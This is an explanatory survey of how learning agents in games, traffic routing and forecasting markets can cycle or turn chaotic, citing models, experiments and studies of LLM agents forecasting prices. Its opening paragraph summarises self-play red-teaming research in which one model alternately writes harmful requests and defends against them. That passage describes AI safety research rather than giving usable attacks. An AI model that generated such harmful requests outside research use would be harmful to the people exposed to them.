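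Mickel Liu and colleagues, also in 2025, had one model alternate between writing harmful requests and defending against them. They reported that this produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender, and a defender that was harder to break. Their theoretical argument for safety applies if training reaches a Nash equilibrium. It may not reach one, because attack and defence can cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, where a defence against new attacks may let old ones work again. Better scores on a fixed set of tests do not show whether this happens during training. The structure of the game makes cycling possible for these language models, but it has not been measured in them as it was in the groups of students.

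## Many drivers learning to choose between two routes

In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, one player usually gains what the other loses. Commuters who choose between two roads have more compatible interests, because they all lose time when too many take the same one. Game theorists call this a *congestion game* and have long expected learning to settle in it. The game has a *potential function*, a quantity that falls whenever a driver switches to the quicker road, so learning in small enough steps works like gradient descent and ends at the equilibrium. With larger steps or more drivers, the traffic can cycle or become chaotic.

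### The two-route map

Suppose $N$ drivers make the same trip every day and a share $x$ of them takes route 1. Each driver adds $s_1$ minutes of delay to route 1 or $s_2$ minutes to route 2, so the delays are $s_1Nx$ and $s_2N(1-x)$. They are equal when $x$ is $b = s_2/(s_1+s_2)$. At this share no driver gains by switching, so it is the Nash equilibrium, and it does not depend on $N$.

Every driver learns both delays at the end of the day and adjusts by multiplicative weights with learning rate $\eta$. The log-odds $u$ of taking route 1 therefore fall by $\eta$ times the extra delay on that route:

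$$u_{t+1} = u_t - a\,(x_t - b), \qquad u = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad a = \eta N (s_1+s_2).$$

The effective step size $a$ is the learning rate times the number of drivers times the sum of the delay slopes. Doubling the number of drivers doubles $a$, just as doubling the learning rate does.

Close to the equilibrium, a small deviation $v$ in the log-odds changes the share by $b(1-b)\,v$. The next deviation is therefore $v$ times the multiplier

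$$m = 1 - a\,b(1-b).$$

The equilibrium becomes unstable when $m$ passes −1, at $a = 2/(b(1-b))$. This limit is 8 for $b = 0.5$ and about 9.5 for $b = 0.7$.

If each driver adds 0.02 minutes to whichever route they take, and $\eta$ is 0.1 per minute, then $a = 0.004N$ and the limit of 8 corresponds to 2,000 drivers. With this $\eta$, if one route was 10 minutes slower yesterday, its odds today are lower by a factor of about 2.7.

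| Drivers | $a$ | Share on route 1 on successive days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 6 | 60%, 45%, 52%, 49%, 51%, 50% |
| 2,500 | 10 | 60%, 36%, 70%, 24%, 81%, 16% |

With 2,500 drivers, the swings grow until the share of drivers on one route alternates between 86% and 14%. Each driver reacts to yesterday's imbalance as if nobody else would, so together they overcorrect. With more drivers, a given imbalance in the shares makes a larger difference in travel time, so everyone reacts more strongly.

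The product $a\,b(1-b)$ equals the learning rate $\eta$ times the delay at equilibrium, and the equilibrium is stable as long as this product is below 2. At $\eta = 0.1$, the equilibrium is stable if its delay is below 20 minutes, whatever the slopes of the two routes.

### Correct averages and longer delays

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that the share of drivers on route 1 averages exactly $b$ over time, whether the traffic settles, cycles or becomes chaotic. The proof works as it does for matching pennies, except that the log-odds stay within fixed bounds, because a nearly empty route is fast and attracts drivers again.

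Trips can take longer than at equilibrium even when each route's average delay matches its equilibrium value. In the two-day cycle with 2,500 drivers, the crowded route takes 43 minutes and the other takes 7. Each route averages 25 minutes over time, exactly as at equilibrium, so someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that the traffic was in equilibrium. But 86% of the drivers are on the slow route each day, so the average trip takes 38 minutes. A driver who always took the same route would average 25 minutes, so the drivers' regret stays at about 13 minutes per trip.

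The general formula is

$$\frac{\text{average total delay}}{\text{smallest possible total delay}} = 1 + \frac{\text{average of }(x-b)^2}{b(1-b)}.$$

Economists measure the inefficiency of selfish choices by the *price of anarchy*, the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total. In this game it is exactly 1, because the equilibrium also minimizes total delay. It therefore does not reflect the extra delay from cycling, which starts as soon as $a$ passes the stability limit.

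When the two routes are identical and $a$ is above 8, almost every starting point leads to the two-day cycle, and chaos never appears. The swings widen as the number of drivers $N$ rises. With 5,000 drivers, 99.3% of them take one route one day and the other route the next, and the average delay is 97% above the minimum. As $N$ grows further, the average delay approaches twice the minimum, which is the worst possible value and occurs when everyone takes the same route.

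### Unequal routes and chaos

The outcome is more complicated if one route is wider. If each driver adds 0.012 minutes on route 1 and 0.028 on route 2, then $b = 0.7$ and $a$ is still $0.004N$. The stability limit is now about 2,380 drivers.

| Drivers | $a$ | Long-run behaviour of the share on route 1 | Average delay above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | settles at 70% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 12 | alternates between 94% and 46% | 27% |
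| 3,500 | 14 | repeats a cycle of eight days | 31% |
| 4,000 | 16 | moves irregularly | about 30% |
| 5,000 | 20 | repeats 97%, 13%, 99.99% | 78% |

With 4,000 drivers, two runs that start at shares of 60.0% and 60.1% are at 62% and 47% after twelve days. This irregular motion develops through a series of period doublings, as in gradient descent. Chotibut and colleagues measured the same ratio as well, with each gap between doublings about 4.67 times as long as the next.

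They prove that for any $b$ other than one half, the map has *Li–Yorke chaos* once $a$ is large enough, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again. The proof uses Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's 1975 theorem that if a continuous map of an interval has a cycle of length three, it also has cycles of every other length and such a set of starting points.

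A single run is enough to show that a three-day cycle exists with 5,000 drivers. A share that starts at 85% goes to 22%, 99.98% and then 91%, so it is higher after three days. A share that starts very close to 100% is lower after three days. Some starting share between these two must therefore return exactly to itself after three days. It cannot be a fixed point, because the only fixed point between 0 and 100% is at 70%.

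The map for 5,000 drivers thus has Li–Yorke chaos, yet a randomly chosen start leads with probability one to the regular three-day cycle in the table. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos shows that some runs are very complicated, but not that a typical run is complicated or has a positive Lyapunov exponent. The map's *topological entropy*, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable runs grows with their length, is also positive, but that doesn't show that a typical run is complicated either.

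The evidence that typical runs can be chaotic comes from simulation. Chotibut and colleagues computed Lyapunov exponents over a range of $a$ and $b$ and found chaotic regions between regions with stable cycles. At $b = 0.61$ they also found ranges of $N$ with two stable cycles. The share averages 61% in both cycles but swings more widely in one than in the other, so the starting share permanently affects how much time the drivers lose.

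With more than two routes, chaos can occur even if the routes are identical. Suppose two of three identical routes carry equal traffic. Together they behave like one wider route, so the drivers in effect choose between two unequal routes, with $b = 2/3$. The existence proof uses only starting points where two routes carry equal traffic. The proof for a finite number of drivers has a similar restriction, requiring all drivers to begin with the same probabilities.

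### Smaller steps

The classical results on congestion games guarantee convergence if the learning rate is small enough. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, argue that this condition is more restrictive than it looks. The usual proofs divide the learning rate by the largest possible delay, which grows with the number of drivers. Each driver must therefore respond less to a given delay as the number of drivers grows.

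To keep $a$ at 4 with 2,000 drivers, $\eta$ must be 0.05, and the odds of choosing a route fall by 39% if it was 10 minutes slower. With 20,000 drivers on the same roads, $\eta$ must be 0.005, and the same delay lowers the odds by only 5%.

Piliouras and colleagues show that the same instability occurs under other common learning rules, including projected gradient descent. If delays on two identical routes rise as the $p$-th power of traffic, drivers who respond too strongly end up all crowding onto one road instead of splitting evenly. Their average total delay is then $2^p$ times the minimum, or 16 times for $p = 4$. The best guarantees based on equilibria limit this ratio to a value that grows more slowly than $p$.

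The classical theorems still hold for learners who meet their conditions. The disagreement is about which learners are realistic. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which people often respond strongly to differences in payoff, which favours the critics. But the large-population argument assumes that the roads stay the same as the number of drivers grows. On that assumption, 20,000 drivers on the two identical routes would face an equilibrium delay of more than three hours. If road capacity and the number of drivers both grow tenfold, $a$ does not change.

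The model also assumes that everyone reconsiders every day. If only a fifth of the drivers do so and the rest repeat yesterday's choice, the multiplier becomes $1 - \tfrac15 a\,b(1-b)$, and the limit on $a$ is five times as high.

Drivers could also start with large steps and shrink them over time. Suppose $\eta$ is $0.1/\sqrt t$ on day $t$. With 5,000 drivers on the identical routes, $a$ starts at 20 and is below 8 from day 7 onwards. With 50,000 drivers, getting below 8 would take about 625 days, because the waiting time grows with the square of the population. Chotibut and colleagues point out that a growing population can cancel the effect of shrinking steps. If $N$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, $a$ stays roughly constant and the traffic can remain chaotic forever. But such a population would be ten times its original size after 100 days and would keep growing without limit, so this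 is a weak objection for most commuter roads.

Learners can also adapt their learning rates over time. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, prove that chaos can still occur in large populations, even with only two routes. Because the update rule now changes from day to day, the argument from a cycle of length three no longer applies, and the proof needs different methods.

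Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of mobile devices choosing between wireless networks as practical support. With only 20 devices and 3 networks, multiplicative weights and a related method failed to reach equilibrium and did worse than simple greedy choices. A follow-up study attributed this to slow stabilisation, which is a different problem from overshooting and one that larger steps might even help with.

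### Other learning rules, forgetting and fear of accidents

The form of the update matters as well as its size. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three rules that all turn into the replicator dynamics when the steps become infinitely small. In their two-action congestion games, the replicator dynamics always converge. With finite steps, the three rules behave differently:

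| Rule | What happens with large steps |
|---|---|
| Each action's share grows in proportion to one plus the step size times its payoff, as in a breeding population | always converges |
| People compare themselves with a random other person and copy better results | converges, becomes unstable or turns chaotic, depending on the equilibrium |
| Multiplicative weights | always becomes unstable, and turns chaotic except in a symmetric case |

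The difference is probably due to how strongly each rule responds. Under multiplicative weights, the odds change by a factor that grows exponentially with the step size, whereas under the breeding rule this factor can never exceed the ratio of the two payoffs, however large the step.

Forgetting can remove chaos without making the drivers settle. Bielawski and colleagues let the drivers discount a fraction $\sigma$ of their past experience every day, which changes the rule to

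$$u_{t+1} = (1-\sigma)\,u_t - a\,(x_t - b).$$

If $b$ lies between $(1-\sigma)/(2-\sigma)$ and $1/(2-\sigma)$, chaos never appears. When the fixed point becomes unstable, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle. For $\sigma = 0.5$, this range runs from one third to two thirds. Outside the range, a large enough $a$ produces chaos.

Forgetting makes the traffic more predictable, but it also lowers the stability limit. For identical routes the limit is $4(2-\sigma)$, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the traffic becomes unstable at 1,500 drivers instead of 2,000. This happens because drivers who forget more rely less on earlier experience and react more strongly to yesterday's delays.

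When the routes are unequal, forgetting also moves the fixed point towards an even split. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 1,500 drivers on the unequal roads settle at 65% instead of 70%, a permanent error like the ones penalties caused in earlier examples. A regular cycle can also cause longer delays than an irregular one. With $\sigma = 0.6$, 5,000 drivers on these roads alternate between 14% and nearly 100%, and their average delay is 96% above the minimum, compared with 78% if they forget nothing.

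Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, add fear of rare accidents. Their drivers share a belief $q$ about the risk on route 1, which rises with the traffic there and adds to the perceived cost of that route:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t - a\,(x_t - b + c\,q_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = (1-k)\,q_t + k\,(p_0 + p_1 x_t).$$

Here $c$ is the weight drivers give to an accident, $k$ is how fast they update their belief, and $p_0 + p_1x$ is the risk signal they receive.

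Drivers' belief about the risk can steady the traffic. After a crowded day on route 1, many drivers leave it, but their belief about the risk has also risen, so some of them stay away the next day instead of all rushing back. The stability test confirms this for $k = 0.5$ and $cp_1 = 1$, where the limit on $a\,x^*(1-x^*)$ at the equilibrium share $x^*$ rises from 2 to 3.

In the basic two-route map, a stable equilibrium attracts every start that uses both routes, but in this model it may not. Metaxas and Sapsis find cases in which a stable equilibrium coexists with periodic and chaotic attractors, so the starting share and belief decide whether the traffic settles. They also find closed loops, which the basic map cannot have because its state is a single number. The time averages still converge to the equilibrium, which lies below $b$ because drivers avoid the risky route.

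### Drivers who never stop exploring

In all these models, drivers know the delay on the road they did not take. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) instead simulates drivers who learn mainly from their own trips. They use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each driver keeps an estimate $Q$ of the travel time on every route. After a trip that took time $r$, the estimate for the chosen route becomes $Q + \alpha(r - Q)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The driver usually takes the route with the lowest estimate, but picks one at random with a small probability, which stays constant because traffic conditions might change.

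The simulated network has three routes. "Up" and "down" each combine a road that always takes 1 unit of time with a road that takes longer as more drivers use it. "Cross" uses both congestible roads and neither of the fixed ones. If half the drivers take "up" and half take "down", every trip takes 1.5 units. A single driver who then switches to "cross" needs only about 1, which attracts others. At the Nash equilibrium, everyone takes "cross" and every trip takes 2. Closing "cross" would make all trips faster, which is known as the *Braess paradox*.

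The Q-learners either settle near the equilibrium or cycle, depending on their settings. In the cycles, travel times suddenly improve towards 1.5 and then gradually worsen towards 2. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to a delay in learning, because drivers rarely update their estimates for routes they do not use. When nearly everyone crosses, drivers' estimated travel time for "cross" rises until many of them have a lower, outdated estimate for another route and switch to it. Crossing then becomes fast again, but most drivers only find out when they happen to explore it.

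These cycles can give shorter average trips than the equilibrium does, because the equilibrium in the Braess network is a poor arrangement and every driver can gain when traffic moves away from it. In the two-route map, the equilibrium is already the best arrangement, so cycling always lengthens the average trip.

In a market, competing firms can fall into an *Edgeworth cycle*, in which they undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. Economists treat such cycles as a form of tacit collusion, because the firms earn more than at the competitive equilibrium without any agreement. Earlier studies found that Q-learning programs can produce these cycles when setting prices. The Q-learning drivers show the same pattern of sudden improvement and slow decline, and they also do better than at the equilibrium. This benefits everyone on the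 road, whereas customers pay higher prices when firms collude.

Collusion between pricing programs is fragile. Carissimo and colleagues cite a study in which it disappeared when the programs explored by choosing the equilibrium price instead of a random one. The helpful cycles in their own simulations are fragile for a different reason. They also let drivers learn about the other routes from other people's trips, and the cycles appear when all drivers learn quickly from their own trips and slowly from those of others. But a single driver does better with the opposite settings, so when a separate designer chooses the settings for each driver, the designers end up with different settings and most or all of the gain over the equilibrium is lost.

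## Forecasters whose forecasts move the outcome

Farmers have to decide how much to plant months before they sell the harvest, so they rely on a price forecast. When they expect a high price they plant more, and the larger harvest brings the price down. Economists call this a *cobweb market* and have used it to explain cycles in the prices of farm products such as pigs. As with retrained predictive models, the forecast changes the outcome, but here many people forecast separately and the price depends on the average of their forecasts.

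Suppose the equilibrium price is 60, and each unit by which the average forecast exceeds 60 lowers the price by 1.5 units. If everyone expects the last price to repeat, the multiplier is −1.5, so a first forecast of 64 leads to prices of 54, 69, 46.5 and 80.25.

More cautious farmers might correct only half of their last error. Their forecasts are then 64, 59 and 60.25, and the prices are 54, 61.5 and 59.6. The multiplier is now −0.25, so the market settles, as the road forecasts settled with smaller steps.

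### Choosing between a free forecast and a costly one

People can also change how they forecast. In 1997 William Brock and Cars Hommes studied a cobweb market in which sellers choose between two forecasting rules every period. One rule is free and predicts that the next price will equal the last one. The other costs money but predicts the next price perfectly, including the effect of everyone else's forecasts. Sellers tend to pick the rule that earned more in the last period, after costs.

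If a share $n$ of the sellers pays and the response strength is $s$, the multiplier is

$$m = -\frac{s\,(1-n)}{1+s\,n}.$$

For $s = 1.5$, the market is stable as long as more than one sixth of the sellers pay for the accurate forecast. But near the equilibrium the free forecast is almost as good, so the accurate one isn't worth its cost. If sellers respond strongly to profits, nearly all of them stop paying and the price begins to swing. Large enough swings make the accurate forecast worth buying again. If 95% of sellers then buy it, the multiplier is −0.03 and a deviation of 10 shrinks to 0.3. Most sellers then stop paying again, and the deviation takes about nine periods to grow back.

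Brock and Hommes showed that the market can go through period doubling into chaos as sellers respond more strongly to differences in profit. If they respond weakly, enough of them keep paying for a forecast they don't need, and this keeps the price stable.

Barucci and Posch (1996) prove in *The Rise of Complex Beliefs Dynamics* that beliefs can also keep moving when everyone sticks to one rule. In one of their examples, investors assume that a share's price and dividend vary randomly around fixed averages, and keep updating their estimates of both averages. Expecting a higher dividend raises the price, but when investors expect a higher price, the firm lowers its dividend. For one exact combination of parameters, the two estimates end up circling the equilibrium, and different runs end on different loops. In a model of an open economy, the estimates can approach a limit cycle. The equations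 of these economies are all linear. The cycles arise because the investors' assumption of fixed averages is correct only at the equilibrium.

### Laboratory markets with opposite feedback

In 2003, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues tested in Amsterdam how the direction of feedback affects human forecasters. They described the experiment in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004) and in the journal version, *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). They divided 78 people into 13 markets of six. In each of 50 periods, participants predicted the next price and earned more the closer they came. They saw past prices and their own forecasts, but not other people's forecasts or the pricing rule.

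Six groups had negative feedback, as in a cobweb market. Seven had positive feedback, as in a stock market, where people who expect a higher price buy more and so raise it. With $\bar f_t$ as the average forecast, the rules were

$$p_t = 60 \mp \tfrac{20}{21}\,(\bar f_t - 60) + \text{noise},$$

with a minus sign for negative feedback and a plus sign for positive. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

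Under negative feedback the price swung widely at first, but in most groups it settled near 60 before the tenth period. Under positive feedback, people's forecasts came together within two or three periods, but usually at a price other than 60. The price then moved slowly up and down. Most of these swings seemed to be shrinking, while in two groups the price stayed above 60. Heemeijer and colleagues thought all the groups might converge given more time, so the experiment shows slow oscillation but not a lasting cycle.

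The feedback was equally strong in both cases. If everyone had simply repeated the last price, the deviation would have shrunk by 5% per period in both. The stability test shows how differently other rules work:

| Forecasting rule | Multiplier, negative feedback | Multiplier, positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last price | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct half of the last error | 0.02 | 0.98 |
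| Add the last price change to the last price | −2.3 (the larger of two) | complex, size 0.98, one swing in about 29 periods |

Cautious forecasting removes a deviation almost at once under negative feedback, but makes it fade more slowly under positive feedback. Following the trend makes prices diverge under negative feedback, so people who try it make large errors and soon give it up. Under positive feedback, it produces long price swings.

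The payments also gave people little reason to move away from a wrong price under positive feedback. If everyone forecasts 50, the price is 50.5 and each person earns over 99% of the maximum. Under negative feedback, the same forecasts lead to a price of 69.5, and nobody earns anything. The experiment also contradicts the idea that individual errors cancel out in a large enough market. After Heemeijer and colleagues excluded periods with obvious mistakes, the error of the group's average forecast made up, on average, more than 60% of the total squared error in both treatments.

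Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, reproduces both outcomes with one model. Simulated forecasters switch between four rules, favoring those that have recently been more accurate. Most come to use cautious correction under negative feedback and trend-following under positive feedback. The model fits closely, but the fit is not an independent test because the four rules resemble those that researchers had already estimated from people's forecasts in such experiments.

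*The term structure of cross-sectional dispersion of expectations in a Learning-to-Forecast Experiment* (Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena, 2018) reproduced the experimental result that the equilibrium predicts prices well only under negative feedback. The explanation for this result is harder to test on real markets, where nobody knows the equilibrium price. *Booms busts and behavioural heterogeneity* uses a similar switching model to explain long deviations of the S&P 500 share index from its fundamental value, but has to rely on a formula for that value.

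### Language models as forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the experiment with groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents. Each agent saw all past prices and its own reasoning from a limited number of earlier rounds. With three rounds of reasoning and a temperature of 1, the markets behaved as follows:

| Forecasters | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
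|---|---|---|
| People | settle within about 10 periods | swing slowly, with or without settling |
| GPT-4 | settle in 10 to 15 periods | settle quickly, slightly above 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | settle in about 25 periods, with swings that sometimes grow | swing widely and very slowly |

A price slightly above 60 can persist because the forecast errors that sustain it are tiny. For the price to stay at 62, the average forecast only has to be 62.1, a difference much smaller than the noise.

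GPT-4 agents that saw their reasoning from only the last round did not converge under either kind of feedback. What agents see in their context can therefore decide whether a market settles, even with the same model and pricing rule. Random sampling also mattered. One GPT-3.5 price boom ended after an agent forecast a price 2.5 units below its previous forecast, although it had predicted a further rise in its written reasoning.

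In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer and older models in a different market with positive feedback. In an earlier experiment with the same design, five of six human groups produced bubbles. The slope is again 20/21, but the price now depends on forecasts for the following period. Since the agents know only the previous price, they have to forecast two periods ahead.

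This makes trend-following much more destabilizing. If everyone extends the last price change over both periods, the larger multiplier is 1.8, so the price can move further and further from 60 until forecasts reach a cap of 1,000. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. When all six agents used the same model, four models, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B produced one in 40% of runs. With GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, the price stayed at or very near 60. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

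A model that keeps prices stable in a market made up of its own copies may not do so when mixed with other models. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles among their own copies, but about half of the mixed runs had a bubble, sometimes after a long calm period.

They also placed one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend when that forecast earned too little. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the others, and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini adjusted more cautiously and dampened the swings, but earned only 320 points per period.

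### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

In the markets above, researchers supplied the forecasting rules or the forecasters. Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) let the rules evolve in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*. Their simulated traders divide their money between a stock with a random dividend and a safe asset. Each trader has many rules, each with conditions and a forecast. For example, a rule might predict a certain rise when the price is above its recent average. Traders rely on the rules that have been most accurate among those whose conditions are currently met.

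From time to time, a *genetic algorithm* revises each trader's rules. It deletes some of the least accurate ones and replaces them with altered copies or combinations of better ones. New rules change the traders' demand and therefore the price, which changes how accurate all the other rules are.

The result depended on how often the traders revised their rules. When they revised them about every 1,000 periods, their forecasts became similar and the price stayed close to the rational-expectations equilibrium, at which forecasts are correct on average. Conditions based on past prices are useless there, and few rules used them. When the traders revised their rules about every 250 periods, many rules did use such conditions, and the price went through temporary bubbles and crashes. The rules kept changing without settling. Arthur also reported that when he tested a successful trader's rules by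 putting them back into the market much later, they were no longer successful.

This is a standard example of complex behaviour, but the label is less well justified here than "chaos" is for the logistic map. The dividend and the genetic algorithm are both random, so the traders' rules would keep changing even if no trader gained from the changes. The continuing change is evidence that traders are adapting to one another only if the new rules are useful.

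In *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, Ehrentreich found that the algorithm's mutation step, which randomly alters rules, tended to add conditions whether or not they improved forecasts. If mutation switches an unused condition on with probability $u$ and a used one off with probability $v$, the share in use drifts towards $u/(u+v)$. For $u = v$ this is one half, even if every condition is worthless. More frequent revision means more mutation, so this bias can make it look as if faster learning leads traders to use past prices.

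When Ehrentreich (2004) corrected the mutation step in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*, the traders learned to ignore the conditions at every revision speed. He says this only partly supports the view that such traders always find the equilibrium, because simulated prices still behaved differently at different speeds. His correction therefore removes the main evidence that traders learn to use past prices, but leaves some evidence that revision speed matters.

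The foreword to Ehrentreich's later book, *Agent-Based Modeling*, accepts that the original results depend on how the mutation step works, and that the rich pattern of trading does not appear with his version of that step. The book argues that useless trading rules can survive when selection is weak. If so, their presence in a market does not prove that they are profitable.

### The El Farol bar and a bar that learns

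Arthur's best-known example of self-defeating forecasts is the *El Farol problem* of 1994, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. If all of them expect last week's attendance to repeat, a week with 40 visitors is followed by one with 100, then 0, then 100 again. No forecast that everyone shares can be right, because it leads either everyone to go or everyone to stay home.

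In Arthur's simulations, people had different sets of forecasting rules, and each person used whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance averaged about 60 but kept fluctuating. As with the two-route traffic, the average can be correct without the system settling.

In *AI-Farol*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) add a bar that also learns, by changing its prices. They argue that slow learning by both the bar and its visitors should lead to an approximate equilibrium, while fast learning could cause lasting oscillations. For example, a bar with too few visitors cuts its prices and draws a crowd, the crowd puts people off, and the bar cuts its prices again when attendance falls.

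They tested four kinds of customers against four kinds of bars, with ten customers and ten runs for each combination. Some results for average attendance were:

| Customers | Bar | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average their recent observations | Predicts demand by regression | 5.60 | 5.72 | 5.74 |
| Update beliefs by Bayes' rule | Predicts demand by regression | 2.24 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
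| Multiplicative weights | Fixed price | 4.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Multiplicative weights | Q-learning | 5.46 | 7.89 | 8.56 |

The customers in the first row hardly changed their behaviour. The Bayesian customers changed theirs, and their runs became more alike over time, which suggests that they were settling. Customers using multiplicative weights learned to stay at home when the price was fixed, and the bar ended up making a small loss. When the bar used Q-learning, attendance was still rising after 1,000 rounds.

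The experiment did not test the argument about speed, because Polenakis and colleagues varied the type of learner but not the learning rates. They also do not claim to have found a limit cycle, since they analysed only averages and spreads across runs, and averages can hide a cycle. For example, if every run alternates between 0 and 10 visitors, but half start at 0 and half at 10, the average is 5 in every round.

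The best hint of lasting oscillation comes from the runs with multiplicative-weights customers and the Q-learning bar. The spread between runs, relative to the average, rose from 0.07 after 10 rounds to 0.18 after 1,000. Runs at different points of a cycle could produce this, but so could runs that settle in different places or are still in a long transient. Polenakis and colleagues say that distinguishing these cases would require round-by-round records of individual runs. They also say that a direct test of their argument would vary both learning rates while keeping the types of learner fixed.

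Instability also arose without mutual adaptation. When the regression bar faced the customers in the first row, the spread of its prices between runs grew about ninefold from 100 to 1,000 rounds, although attendance barely changed. The bar's regression had apparently attributed random variation in attendance to its prices.

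## Randomly drawn games with many actions and players

Researchers study matching pennies and two-route traffic because these games are simple, so the results don't show how common cycles and chaos are among games in general. They can instead draw many games at random and measure the share in which learners settle. Ecologists have used the same method to study the stability of ecosystems.

If two players each have $N$ actions, their game has $N^2$ outcomes. For each outcome, a computer draws one payoff per player from a bell curve, with a chosen correlation $\Gamma$ between the two payoffs. At $\Gamma = -1$ the game is zero-sum, at 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at 1 both players always receive the same payoff. The payoffs then stay fixed while the players learn.

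### Games with two actions each

Two-action games fall into a few classes. In a *dominance-solvable* game, at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other does, which leaves a single pure equilibrium. A *coordination* game has two pure equilibria, as when two drivers must both keep left or both keep right (or, with the labels reversed, must choose differently). A *cyclic* game has none, and best replies go round in a circle as in matching pennies. Counting the possible orders of the payoffs gives the share of each class:

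| Payoff correlation | Dominance-solvable | Coordination | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, found by simulation that dominance-solvable games are the most common type at every correlation between the players' payoffs. Most random 2 × 2 games are therefore easy to learn, even when the players' interests are opposed.

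### Experience-weighted attraction

The studies of random games mostly use *experience-weighted attraction*, a learning rule that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed in 1999 and that describes people's behaviour in simple games fairly well. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$, called an attraction, for every action. In the version used most often, the score and the probability $x_i$ of choosing the action are

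$$Q_i' = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + v_i, \qquad x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}},$$

where $v_i$ is the action's average payoff against the other players' current strategies. The *memory loss* $\alpha$ is the fraction of the old score that a player forgets each round. The *intensity of choice* $\beta$ determines how strongly a difference in scores affects the player's choice. At $\beta = 0$ the player ignores the scores, and at very high $\beta$ the player nearly always picks the action with the highest one.

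Without memory loss, this is multiplicative weights with step size $\beta$. Memory loss keeps the scores bounded. If one action always earns 0.5 more than the other, the difference between their scores levels off at $0.5/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the player ends up choosing the better action 73% of the time. Memory loss thus pulls players towards choosing all actions equally often, and the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ measures the strength of this pull relative to the effect of payoffs.

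In matching pennies, the multipliers at the equilibrium are $1 - \alpha \pm i\beta$, so play settles if

$$\beta^2 < 2\alpha - \alpha^2.$$

Without memory loss, no positive $\beta$ satisfies this. At $\beta = 0.1$, forgetting slightly more than half a percent per round is enough.

Memory has the opposite effect if players average their payoffs instead of adding them up, so that $Q_i' = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + \alpha v_i$. The equilibrium is then stable when $\alpha < 2/(1+\beta^2)$. At $\beta = 2$, players settle if they forget less than 40% per round and cycle if they forget more. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* that a long memory gives each new payoff less weight when players average, but not when they accumulate. The full rule has a parameter $\kappa$ that runs from averaging at 0 to accumulation at 1, so whether long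 memory stabilises or destabilises learning depends on $\kappa$. Forgetting also had mixed effects in the two-route game.

Learners may also settle somewhere other than an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In one example that Pangallo and colleagues analyse, mutual cooperation becomes stable when players give less than two thirds of the normal weight to the payoffs of actions they did not take, because they then underestimate how much they could gain by defecting.

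Some cyclic games with two actions can become chaotic, particularly when one action has an advantage over the other. Chaos requires steps of finite size, because with infinitely small steps the state moves smoothly in a plane, where paths cannot cross.

### Fifty actions each

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated random two-player games with 50 actions each, using the accumulating rule. The state has 98 free probabilities. They averaged over at least ten games at each combination of payoff correlation and memory loss. Their results, together with those of a later study that repeated and extended them, give the following map:

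| Payoff correlation $\Gamma$ | Large $\alpha/\beta$ (short memory) | Small $\alpha/\beta$ (long memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to −1 | one fixed point | one fixed point unless $\alpha/\beta$ is very small |
| About −0.6 | one fixed point | chaos, with the most complicated attractors |
| Close to 0 | one fixed point | limit cycles and chaos |
| Positive | one fixed point | many fixed points, and the start decides which one |

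The boundaries are blurred because two games drawn with the same settings can behave differently. Galla and Farmer measured an attractor's complexity by its *dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the state moves. They said they did not understand why the dimension peaks near −0.6.

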